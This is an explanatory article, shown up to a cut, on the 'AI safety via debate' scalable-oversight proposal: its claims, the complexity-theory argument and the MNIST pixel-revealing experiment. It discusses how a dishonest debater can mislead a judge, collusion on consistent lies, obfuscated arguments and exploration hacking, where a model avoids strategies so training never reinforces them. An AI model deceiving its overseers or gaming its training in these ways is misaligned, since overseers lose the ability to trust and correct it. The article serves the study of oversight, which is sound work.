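# AI safety via debate: from image-classification experiments to language-model debate

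## What is debate meant to do, and what did its authors claim?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two copies of a system, the debaters, argue before a judge, who is either a person or a weaker model standing in for one. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning copy. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their paper is mostly argument, but it also reports one small machine-learning experiment on images of handwritten digits and some informal games between people. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the term researchers use for methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably supervise a stronger AI system. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still lists debate among the primary approaches to it.

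### Where human judgement runs out

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by whether a human supervisor can perform them or only judge the results. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture or picking up a block with a robot gripper, and a system can learn those by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform, but a person can still recognise when they are done correctly. For example, few people could make a robot with unfamiliar controls do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. A system can learn these tasks through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or rank its outputs and training pushes it towards the higher-rated ones.

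Problems arise when a person cannot tell a good output from a bad one even after seeing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind research agenda, gives machine code, a corporate network and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem as examples. In such cases the reward still depends on the supervisor's judgment, even though that judgment is no longer a reliable guide to the truth. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that if annotators cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training produces models that merely sound truthful. This can happen without any intent to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up essay to the 2018 debate paper, points out that a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth apart from whatever people say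 is best.

One remedy is to have an AI system point out the flaws the person missed. But the criticism may be wrong in a way the person cannot see, so somebody has to criticise it too, and so on. Irving and colleagues present debate as the natural limit of this process.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
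3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as the paper's example, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The question can be an everyday one, such as whether to interview a job applicant, given her résumé and links to her past work. If the material is too long for the judge to read, the debaters may reveal small pieces of it, and the rules have to guarantee that those pieces are genuine. Debate isn't useful for a question such as how a coin landed if the judge can't see the coin.

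Each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to lie, and both may pick the right one. In experiments, however, researchers usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so that they can count how often the correct answer wins. The debater with the correct answer is then called the honest debater and its opponent the dishonest one.

Training works by self-play: the system competes against copies of itself and learns from the wins and losses, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in Go, chess and shogi. Ideally the play settles into a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. The authors' favourite analogy also comes from Go. A novice can't tell whether a single AlphaZero move is good, but if two copies of AlphaZero play on from that move to the end of the game, the novice only has to check the score.

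AI safety via debate is easily confused with "multi-agent debate", a cooperative technique in which several models combine their answers to improve accuracy and no weaker judge picks a winner.

### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues use the question of where to go on holiday to explain why a short exchange might be enough. Alice, the first debater, answers "Alaska", and the judge cannot tell from that alone whether there is a better place. Bob answers "Bali".

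If the judge could reliably tell which of any two destinations is better, the game could end here, and two moves would be enough to find the best one. Bob wins if he can name a better place than Alice's, so her only safe opening is the best place. The judge doesn't have to consider every destination, because Bob has already done so while looking for a way to beat Alice.

Real judges are less reliable. The judge first leans towards Bob's choice, Bali, because it sounds warmer, then towards Alice's choice, Alaska, when she replies that the passport won't arrive in time. Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who felt certain after Bob's opening or Alice's objection would have decided too early. The game therefore ends when one debater resigns, no longer believing that another statement would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels able to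 decide.

Most of what could be said about the two places never comes up, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's mild summers and the option of going to Hawaii instead. Alice would lose if she switched to Hawaii, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The rule that each debater must name its answer before the first move and keep to it is called precommitment.

The possible statements and replies in a debate form a branching tree. With ten plausible replies at each of six turns, the tree holds a million complete lines of argument, and the judge reads only one. The judge can still trust a verdict that rests on passports alone if Alice is good at the game. She would then have raised the passport because it was her best chance of winning, so if that objection fails, her weaker ones would have failed too. The 2019 essay gives an example of another branch, in which Alice also loses, arguably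 by more. She objects that Bali is too hot, Bob replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob says that it is January.

The inference depends on the debaters' skill. If they predict badly which arguments will win, they leave out important points and the answers get worse. The essay's authors hoped that even with weak debaters, misleading the judge would still be a losing strategy as long as the opponents were reasonably matched.

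Debate in this form also differs from competitive debating in clubs and universities, where debaters lose points for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered. Here a debater loses if a single argument is refuted, however many others they made. Without this rule, the players could not reduce a large tree of arguments to its most contentious line. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would find the rule unnatural, because a judge who has heard one moving point and one misleading one may still believe the moving one after the misleading one is refuted.

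### A source of reward

None of this arguing has to happen when somebody finally uses the system. Irving and colleagues note that at test time one can stop after the second step, when the system states its answer. The debates exist to generate reward. If wrong answers keep losing the debates that follow them, training pushes the system towards opening with right ones. (The system could still simulate a debate with itself before answering, but nothing in the scheme depends on that.)

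Human judging is slow and costly, so the authors also proposed training a separate model to predict the human verdict and using it to judge most of the debates. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. If so, the judge model can be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, calls debate "a way to get a training signal for complex goals" and says that it does not guarantee robust behaviour on inputs unlike those in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by continuing the training throughout deployment, so that the system's honesty does not drift as its inputs change. That work was led from the UK AI Security Institute, and Irving is a co-author.

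### What counts as a test

To test debate, an experimenter needs questions that the experimenter can answer but the judge cannot, and debaters who are better placed than the judge to find the answers. In 2018 few AI systems could outdo people at anything worth debating, so Irving and colleagues used debaters who knew more than the judge rather than debaters who reasoned better. This setup creates an information gap, in which the debaters see an image or a text that the judge cannot. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, for instance, the debaters have read a science fiction story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the short passages they quote.

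The other possibility is a capability gap, in which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less able to understand it. This is closer to the situation that first worried the authors, since a supervisor of a very capable system may have all the documents and still not follow them. A capability gap is also harder to arrange. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) recommends the information gap as the better test bed for models up to the level of GPT-4.

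Debate experiments usually measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge chooses the correct answer. Judge accuracy means little without a comparison, and two are common. The judge-alone baseline is the judge's accuracy with no debater. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, a single "consultant" argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions. They designed it as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where one person faces one adviser of unknown honesty.

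A win over consultancy shows that an opponent helps against an adviser who may be wrong, but the judge may still have gained nothing from listening. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call consultancy a baseline that is probably easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge-alone baseline is harder to beat when the gap between judge and debaters is smaller. When the story is hidden, the judge starts near chance, so nearly any honest information helps. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's initial probability for either answer was between 45% and 55%. A judge who can already see all the material starts much higher, and a bad debate can lower the score.

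### Six claims

The 2018 paper labels one sentence a "claim". It then lists three more propositions as things to hope for if the claim is true. Much of the argument also depends on two propositions that are not on the list.

1. **Lying is harder than refuting a lie.** This is the central claim. Leike and colleagues paraphrased it as saying that telling the truth is easier than lying, which is not quite the same. The original compares the liar's task with the opponent's: lies may be easy to tell, so long as exposing them is easier still. The intuition is that a false statement has to fit every surrounding fact the opponent can point to, and each patch is one more thing to defend. Leike and colleagues asked whether this holds for statements that are not easy to check.

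2. **Equilibrium play is honest.** In every Nash equilibrium, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The authors admitted that rewarding a system for being convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They found that the obvious fix makes matters worse. If both debaters earn a reward for honest behaviour, the game stops being a contest, and since nobody can define honesty in advance, the two can collude on consistent lies. They were also frank that practical systems only ever get near an equilibrium, and that their hope of honest play in its neighbourhood was "far from a solid argument".

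3. **Self-play finds that equilibrium and stays there.** Self-play had worked in Go and other games, but the authors knew of no theory explaining why it should converge. They described a cycle that could ruin it: both debaters learn honesty, then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Buhl and colleagues add exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them.

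4. **Debaters lose no ability compared with unrestricted systems.** The paper's wording is "approximately as strong". A safe method that yields weaker systems may simply go unused. Learning to debate an answer might take more model capacity than learning the answer, and it certainly takes more computation. On the other side, the authors suggested that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think in any case, and that people may not want answers that no system can explain.

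5. **A short debate can stand for a very large body of argument.** This is the lesson of the holiday example, and a result from complexity theory supports it in an idealised setting. It is less clear for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence at once. The authors' suggestion was that one debater summarises the evidence and the other attacks any part of the summary. That works when the pieces combine by something like addition; they did not know whether it works otherwise. Failure would at least be visible: if the judge's opinion still swings with each new statement at the end, the debate was too short.

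6. **Human judges are good enough.** People tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, so a false opening that flatters the judge may survive any rebuttal. A debate about a proof thousands of pages long might come down to one inference full of terms the judge has never met. The 2019 essay suggests that debate acts as an amplifier: above some threshold of ability the judge's reasoning gets better, and below it the judge's biases get worse. Nobody knew on which side people fall. The 2018 paper proposed majority votes, selection and training of judges, and an instruction to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can defend the admission. An honest "this can't be settled" does no harm.

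Irving and colleagues explicitly called two of these claims empirical: whether lying is harder than refutation in a given setting (claim 1) and whether people are adequate judges (claim 6). They treated honest equilibria and the success of self-play (claims 2 and 3) similarly, as the reason experiments were needed. OpenAI's post lists the lack of a guarantee of optimal play, the extra computation that might make debate uncompetitive, and the possible weakness of human judges, and calls most of these empirical questions, so at least part of claim 4 is also empirical. Only the claim about the power of short debates (claim 5) came with a theorem, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

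The claims depend on one another. How hard it is to lie depends on the judge, so claim 1 cannot hold for a judge who fails claim 6, and an honest equilibrium is of little use if training never reaches it. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues stated several of these dependencies as assumptions. Their argument assumes that training reaches an approximate equilibrium, that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough, and that the form of debate prevents a dishonest debater from winning with an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Their standard is weaker than the 2018 paper's, because it allows the system to be wrong in a small, bounded fraction of cases at equilibrium. Even so, they did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for a system's safety on this basis.

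## How could a weak judge settle a question it cannot answer?

The proof behind the claim about short debates uses computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. For the proof, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that is fast and never makes mistakes, but is too limited to answer the hard questions alone. The debaters have unlimited computing time. Irving and colleagues can then work out exactly which questions the program answers correctly alone and which it answers correctly with the debaters' help.

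### From answering to refereeing

A "quick" algorithm here is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. It includes whether a given number is prime, even one with hundreds of digits. Irving and colleagues match P to supervised learning, in which a system learns by imitation. Such a system can correct for its teachers' random mistakes, but otherwise it can't go beyond what they know.

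NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, deciding whether an enormous sudoku has a solution seems to require a very long search, but checking a completed grid is easy. A supervisor who can only check answers can therefore train a system on problems the supervisor could never solve. This is reinforcement learning with a human scorer, as in the robot's backflip.

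For the holiday question, nothing Alice could show the judge would prove that no place beats Alaska, so testing her answer takes a reply from Bob. This two-move debate corresponds to the complexity class Σ₂P, two levels above P in the polynomial hierarchy. Each further move goes up one level.

Let q be the question and H the judge's program, which outputs yes or no. The symbol ∃x means "there is an x" and stands for a choice by Alice, who wants the judge to output yes. The symbol ∀y means "for every y" and covers every reply Bob might make.

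| Moves in the debate | The answer is yes if | Class | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | answers the question |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | checks an answer |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | judges an answer and one reply |
| a fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | judges a debate of n moves |
| a number that grows polynomially with the question | the same formula, with more moves | PSPACE | judges a long debate |

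PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. A computation that uses little memory can still take a very long time. For example, a counter with 100 binary digits can count past 10³⁰. Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than P, though nobody has proved that the two differ.

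### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many moves solves the problem.

The proof starts from a standard result that every PSPACE problem can take the form in the table's last row. For each such problem, there is a polynomial-time program H and a polynomial number of moves such that the answer to q is yes exactly when the formula is true. The proof then treats the formula as a game in which Alice chooses x₀, Bob chooses x₁, Alice chooses x₂ and so on, and H determines the winner from all the choices. The formula is true exactly when Alice has a strategy that wins whatever Bob chooses. So if both play optimally, Alice wins when the answer is yes and Bob wins when it is no.

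The answer comes mostly from a textbook result much older than AI debate. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, described games in which two players with unlimited computing power "argue" before a polynomial-time referee. She credited Chandra and colleagues with the proof that such games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues later interpreted the referee as a human supervisor and the players as AI systems in training.

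PSPACE can also be defined as polynomial-depth recursion. This definition corresponds to amplification, a related proposal in which a person splits a question into subquestions, the system answers them, and the person combines those answers into a final one for the system to learn from.

### Six primes or seven

Counting primes shows how little the judge has to do. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose the judge can add and can test one number for primality, but has no time to check all sixteen. Alice claims there are seven primes.

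Alice must now split the range in half and state how many primes each half contains. Bob names a half where her count is wrong, she splits that half, and they carry on until a single number is left.

| Split | Alice claims | True counts | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 primes in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
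| 4 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | neither is prime | 15 |

The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses.

Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere. If she had claimed five primes in 1–8, she would have ended up defending the claim that, say, 4 or 6 is prime. But she has to put it somewhere, because the judge checks at every split that her two counts add up to the number she is defending. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob can name it. If Alice had started with six and split truthfully, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

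The judge has learned only that 15 is not prime and that Alice therefore lost, which doesn't establish that the answer is six. The judge accepted her count of four primes in 1–8 without checking it. The right answer comes from Alice's opening claim. Because any false total loses to a good opponent, a well-trained Alice opens with six.

Each split halves the range, so the number of splits is the base-2 logarithm of the range's original size. Sixteen numbers take four splits, 1,024 take ten, and about a million take twenty. For all numbers of up to 300 binary digits, the judge would need about 300 additions and one primality test. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for numbers of n binary digits, or about 10⁴⁵ steps for n = 300.

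The same trick works for a long computation. Alice states what the computer's memory holds at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. They keep halving until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. This works only if no step involves chance. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches how the textbook result behind Theorem 1 uses the same idea. A computation with limited memory may run for exponentially many steps, but repeated halving narrows the dispute to two neighbouring steps in polynomially many rounds.

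Outside mathematics, debaters cannot halve a dispute so neatly, but they can still narrow it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program and a second system that reviews it.

1. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function through, step by step, to show that the value is right.
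3. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a software library, and says that the library doesn't behave as the coder assumes.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge only has to look up a version number, and never has to understand the rest of the change.

### A game of Go as a debate

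In the second illustration, the question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Go. The debaters settle it by playing the game, without splitting the question. One argues "yes" as the first player and the other argues "no" as the second. The judge checks that each move is legal and counts the score.

The claim that the first player can force a win has exactly the same form as the formula: there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, ending in a won position. If both sides play perfectly, the side that wins the game was right about the question. When the players are strong but imperfect, the result is only evidence, not proof. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur who watches one game between two professionals and concludes that the winner is probably the better player, even though the amateur can't assess any of the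 moves.

The game needs a limit on the number of turns to fit the theorem. Professional games very rarely last more than 400 moves, but mathematicians have constructed artificial ones that run past 10⁴⁷. If the honest answer lies beyond the limit, Irving and colleagues let Alice claim that the game can't be decided within, say, 100 moves. The two then play, with Alice stalling and Bob trying to win quickly. Her claim was false if Bob wins in time; otherwise, her answer of "I don't know" is justified.

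### What the theorem takes for granted

The conditions of Theorem 1 are easiest to appreciate by removing them from the prime-counting game one at a time.

Suppose the range runs to 1,024, which contains 172 primes, and the judge's only mistake is to think that 91 is prime, although 91 is 7 × 13. A judge who tested numbers at random would make this mistake about once in a thousand tries, but Alice can exploit it every time. She claims 173 primes and counts 91 as the extra one. Bob picks the half containing the error at every split and still loses, because the judge accepts 91 as prime. A dishonest Bob could exploit the opposite mistake in the same way. If the judge believed that 97 was not prime, Bob could challenge an honest Alice on every range containing 97 until she had to defend it. Good players look for whatever wins, so a rare mistake by the judge can decide many debates.

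**Debaters with unlimited computing power.** To name the wrong half, Bob has to know how many primes it really contains. With sixteen numbers he can count them. With numbers of 300 binary digits, he has to do the 10⁴⁵ steps of work that debate spares the judge. If he guesses instead, and only one half is wrong at each split, his chance of arriving at the false prime is one in 2³⁰⁰. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) objects that the 2018 framework requires the honest debater to simulate exponentially many steps, and the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate calls the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong. Real debaters may face an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither of them can locate.

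**Optimal play.** In the game up to 16, suppose Bob carelessly names 1–8 after the first split. Alice's count there is correct, so she can tell the truth from then on. The debate might end with the judge confirming that 7 is prime and awarding the win to Alice, whose total is false. An honest Alice can also lose, by opening with six and then splitting it as three and three. The judge sees nothing unusual in either case. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), an online post that applies the same analysis to several other oversight methods, states that a person who knew the model was optimal could trust its answer but may still be unable to verify it.

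Counting primes involves exact claims. A number is either prime or not, and the counts for two halves of a range must add up to the count for the whole. Few questions about job applicants or economic policy have parts that fit together like this. Even the average of a large data set is hard to debate, because the players would have to split the data into smaller and smaller subsets and describe each one in a way the judge could understand.

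Exactness also affects whether debate needs a second debater. A 1992 theorem established that one powerful but untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper, this result depends on a mathematically precise definition of the task, and it is false in general once the computation has to consult a black box. They model human judgement as a black box because a person can give a verdict, but nobody can write down the procedure that produces it. They show that two competing provers can get around this obstacle, which makes a better case for the second debater than Theorem 1 does.

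### Why the authors called it an analogy

Irving and colleagues describe these arguments as "analogies only", and they did not expect any practical learning algorithm to solve all of PSPACE. But the theorem suggested to them that an ideal debate is limited mainly by the capacity of the models and the quality of their training, rather than by the supervisor's ability. This gave them hope that a safe method need not produce weaker systems.

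If every assumption held, honest answers would be the winning openings on every exact question in PSPACE, and a judge could reward them without understanding why they were right. Nobody would yet know whether self-play finds those openings, because the theorem describes optimal play, not learning. The theorem's wording, "one can choose a polynomial-time judge", also allows a different judging program for each problem. The prime-counting judge adds up counts, and the Go judge applies the rules of Go. A human judge can't be designed for each problem, and has to judge the job applicant, the computer code and the holiday alike.

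Commenters on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* disagreed about how much such proofs are worth. One argued that if P and PSPACE differ, and no physical machine can solve problems outside P, then no machine can play the optimal strategies these proofs describe. The commenter concluded that a safety argument based on optimal play proves nothing about any system people could build. Another accepted that real models would not be optimal but still found the result useful. He compared it to a proof that a learning algorithm would succeed given unlimited data and computing power, which is a reason to trust that algorithm more than one without such a proof.

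Both seem right. The theorem can't show that debate works in a real system, but it does show that debate works under ideal conditions, and a method that failed even then would hardly be worth testing.

A harder objection from the same exchange is that complexity classes describe how effort grows as questions get longer, whereas people have a fixed amount of time and attention. A person can solve a small NP-complete puzzle (one of a kind as hard as anything in NP) but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. A debate of polynomial length might likewise last far longer than anyone would listen. Irving and colleagues pointed out that, in theory, a judge who can follow only a few consecutive statements at a time is enough, because each step can be checked separately, but they suspected that human judges working this way would make more mistakes.

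## What did the pixel-revealing game on handwritten digits show?

In 2018 language models could not yet argue well enough for a debate between them to be worth judging, so Irving and colleagues used images instead of text in their one machine-learning experiment. Two programs saw an image that the judge could not see, and they revealed single pixels of it instead of making statements. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black, each with its correct label. Irving and colleagues explain in their blog post that the full image represents information too extensive for a person to take in, and each pixel represents one point in a discussion.

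### How the game works

The judge is a small convolutional neural network, a type commonly used to recognise images. Irving and colleagues trained it to name the digit in an image from six pixels, picked at random from the nonzero (not fully black) pixels that make up the pen stroke. The network received one grid marking which pixels were visible and another giving their brightness. They trained a second judge in the same way on four pixels. On test images, the six-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with about 10% for random guessing. The researchers then froze both networks so that the debates could not change them.

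In each game, one player must argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both name their digits, then take turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time until the judge, a neural network, has four or six pixels. The network receives only these pixels, not the players' claims. It gives each of the ten digits a score, called a logit, with higher scores for digits it rates as more likely. The player whose digit has the higher score wins, regardless of the other eight scores.

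In an example from the blog post, the picture shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which 5s and 6s share. The honest player reveals pixels in the top right corner, where a 5 has a bar and most 6s have nothing, and the judge decides it is a 5.

Naming the digits first is called precommitment. Irving and colleagues also ran the game without it. In this version, the liar names no digit and wins if the judge scores any wrong digit highest of all ten. The liar can then steer the judge towards a 3 if the honest player reveals one pixel and towards an 8 if they reveal another.

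Both players were search programs, not trained networks. They chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the ones that turn out well. Before each move, the search ran 10,000 trial continuations, called rollouts. Each rollout ended with a full set of pixels, which the search put through the judge network to see who would win. The player then made the move the search had tried most often.

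To decide which moves to try, the search used a rule from DeepMind's Go programs, with a term that favours moves it has rarely tried:

U(s, a) = c · P · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried move a in position s, and the sum runs over all moves available there. The constant c was 1. In the Go programs, P comes from a network trained to predict which moves are promising. Irving and colleagues trained no such network, so every pixel had the same P, one divided by the number of nonzero pixels.

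The search covers very little of the game. If a digit has 150 nonzero pixels, there are about ten trillion ways to play six moves, so 10,000 rollouts give a noisy estimate of the best one. A liar should be free to choose the most promising wrong digit, so Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the lies succeeded. This means that noise in a single game can give the liar the win. To reduce this effect, they played every lie three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate was slightly lower, at 87.7% instead of 88.9% with six pixels and 83.8% instead of 85.2% with four.

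### The results

| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest player wins, no precommitment | Honest player wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest player | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest player | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player did better than the judge alone in every row. The authors argue that this is because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie, so six pixels chosen half honestly and half maliciously are more useful than six random ones. The results support this version of the central claim for these digits and this judge.

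Precommitment greatly helped the honest player, particularly in the shorter game, where its win rate rose from 59.7% to 85.2%. Irving and colleagues connect this to their argument for short debates, reasoning that a player who declares its answer in advance has fewer arguments available, so a few moves are enough to test them.

Moving second is an advantage for either player. The judge sees only the final set of pixels, not their order, so a player with a winning strategy as first mover can also use it as second mover. It at first ignores the opponent's opening pixel and reveals the one it would have started with, then answers each of the opponent's pixels one turn late. A first mover can't copy a second mover's strategy, because it would have to answer pixels that haven't appeared yet. Without precommitment, the honest player won 14 to 17 percentage points more often when it moved second.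 With precommitment the difference was only about three points, presumably because a liar with the last move could no longer switch to whichever wrong digit the pixels happened to resemble.

The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but in debates it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of allowing only nonzero pixels. An 8 has strokes nearly everywhere a 5 does, plus a few more, so almost any pixel of a 5 could also belong to an 8. A 5 has gaps that an 8 doesn't, such as the one at the lower left where an 8 would close its loop. One black pixel from that gap would show that the digit isn't an 8, but the rules don't let the honest player reveal it.

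### How much did the judge gain?

The paper's abstract reports that the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the two figures come from different tasks. The judge alone has to pick one digit out of ten, while the judge of a precommitted debate only has to choose between two. Random guessing would score about 10% on the first task and 50% on the second.

The rule about nine lies removes part of this unfairness, because the liar's free choice of lie makes up for the judge's shorter list of options. If all nine games for an image ended with the same six pixels, the true digit would beat every lie exactly when it had the highest score of all ten, so the honest player's win rate would equal the judge's ordinary accuracy. The two tasks still differ, though, because the honest player knows which lie it is facing and can pick different pixels for each one. Top-right pixels, for example,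 are good evidence against a 6 but weak evidence against a 9. A judge without a debate has to rule out all nine wrong digits with one set of pixels.

The games without precommitment are more comparable to the judge working alone, because in both cases the judge picks from all ten digits and only the choice of pixels differs. In these games, debate raises accuracy by 15 points with six pixels (59.4% to 74.4%) and 11.5 points with four (48.2% to 59.7%), compared with 29.5 and 37 points in the headline figures. With four pixels and the honest player moving first, the gain is under three points.

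*AI safety via debate* includes precommitment in the debate game it proposes, so 88.9% is a fair measure of how often the honest player wins under those rules. The 74.4% figure is a better measure of how much the judge improved at recognising digits.

An average win rate also hides how often a player would have an incentive to lie. Irving and colleagues assigned the honest and dishonest roles in advance, reasoning that if honesty beats every lie, it is the best strategy and a well-trained player would adopt it. But on 11.1% of the images, at least one lie won, so a player free to choose its own label would do better on those images by lying. If these debates supplied the reward for training, they could reward the wrong answer about one time in nine.

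### What the game could not test

The players were not trained. They ran a new search for each image in the test set, and Irving and colleagues describe them as modelling the limit in which debaters generalise without error to new cases. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether self-play would find and keep honest strategies, or whether training for debate would make a system less capable.

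Each player could also test thousands of pixel combinations on the judge before making its first move, because every rollout ended by running the judge network. Debaters facing a human judge would have to guess what convinces that person. It isn't obvious whether this access favours the liar, who can use it to find unusual combinations that fool the network, or the honest player, who can use it to find pixels that expose the lie.

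The judge was a simple network standing in for a person, and it had no prior bias about whether a digit was a 5.

The liar's only false statement was the label. Every pixel came from the real picture, so the honest player never had to show that a piece of evidence was false, only that there was better evidence for another digit. Most lies in ordinary arguments are false statements about facts, and refuting them takes different skills. (The authors' informal cat-or-dog games between people did let players lie in words about what a picture showed.)

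Irving and colleagues deliberately stopped training the judge before the debates began. Further training might have helped the judge, because it could have learned that half its pixels came from the dishonest debater. But that training would have required the true labels, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them.

A second danger of letting judge and player learn together is that they can settle on a code. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, illustrate this with pictures of boats and islands in which sea and sky appear equally often. A helpful player can show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, so the classifier gets everything right from patches that contain no evidence of a boat or an island. Adding a hostile player who shows sky from boat pictures breaks the code. In their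 own version, which they tested on MNIST, the classifier may also answer "Don't know", and the strength of the two players gives a lower bound on how much information the helpful player's evidence carries. They use counterexamples to argue that the 2018 debate game does not straightforwardly provide such a bound.

### Trained players that explain a classifier

A few researchers continued to study image-only debates, mostly for a different purpose. In *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates*, Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022) wanted to explain why an existing image classifier gave a particular answer. They considered the 2018 game hard to scale beyond MNIST, and had their players argue over the classifier's internal features instead of pixels. For example, if the classifier labelled a picture a cat, one player might cite the pointed ears, and the other might cite fur that could equally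 well belong to a dog.

To make the debate manageable, Kori and colleagues compressed the classifier's internal features into a fixed list and trained a simpler copy of the classifier to work from that list. The players were recurrent networks, which keep a memory of the debate so far. The researchers first trained both players to support the classifier's decision, then trained them against each other with reinforcement learning. The reward was based on the simpler copy's predictions from only the features the players had picked.

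*Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* tested the method on simple geometric shapes, MNIST and photographs of animal faces, with debates of 4, 6 and 10 steps. In longer debates, the players' conclusions matched the classifier's prediction more often. The two players generally picked different features, with about 40–60% specific to one side. The paper reports that the players converged to an equilibrium of honest arguments, but "honest" here means faithful to the classifier. If the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, a faithful debate explains why it predicted "cat". The study shows that players can learn a debate game on images, but not whether the game helps a weak judge find the truth. It also had no competing method for comparison.

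*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025), a successor, lets the two players disagree about whether a piece of evidence supports or undermines a label. The resulting explanations matched the classifiers' behaviour more closely than those from conventional methods without argument. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025) criticises the earlier visual debates for relying on a simplified copy of the classifier, which limits how faithful and readable the explanations can be.

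### A rerun with stronger baselines

An online post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, revisits the original question with better controls. The experimenters divided each picture into 36 cells and let the judge see four. Only 58,905 combinations of four cells are possible, so they could compute the players' perfect moves exactly instead of sampling them.

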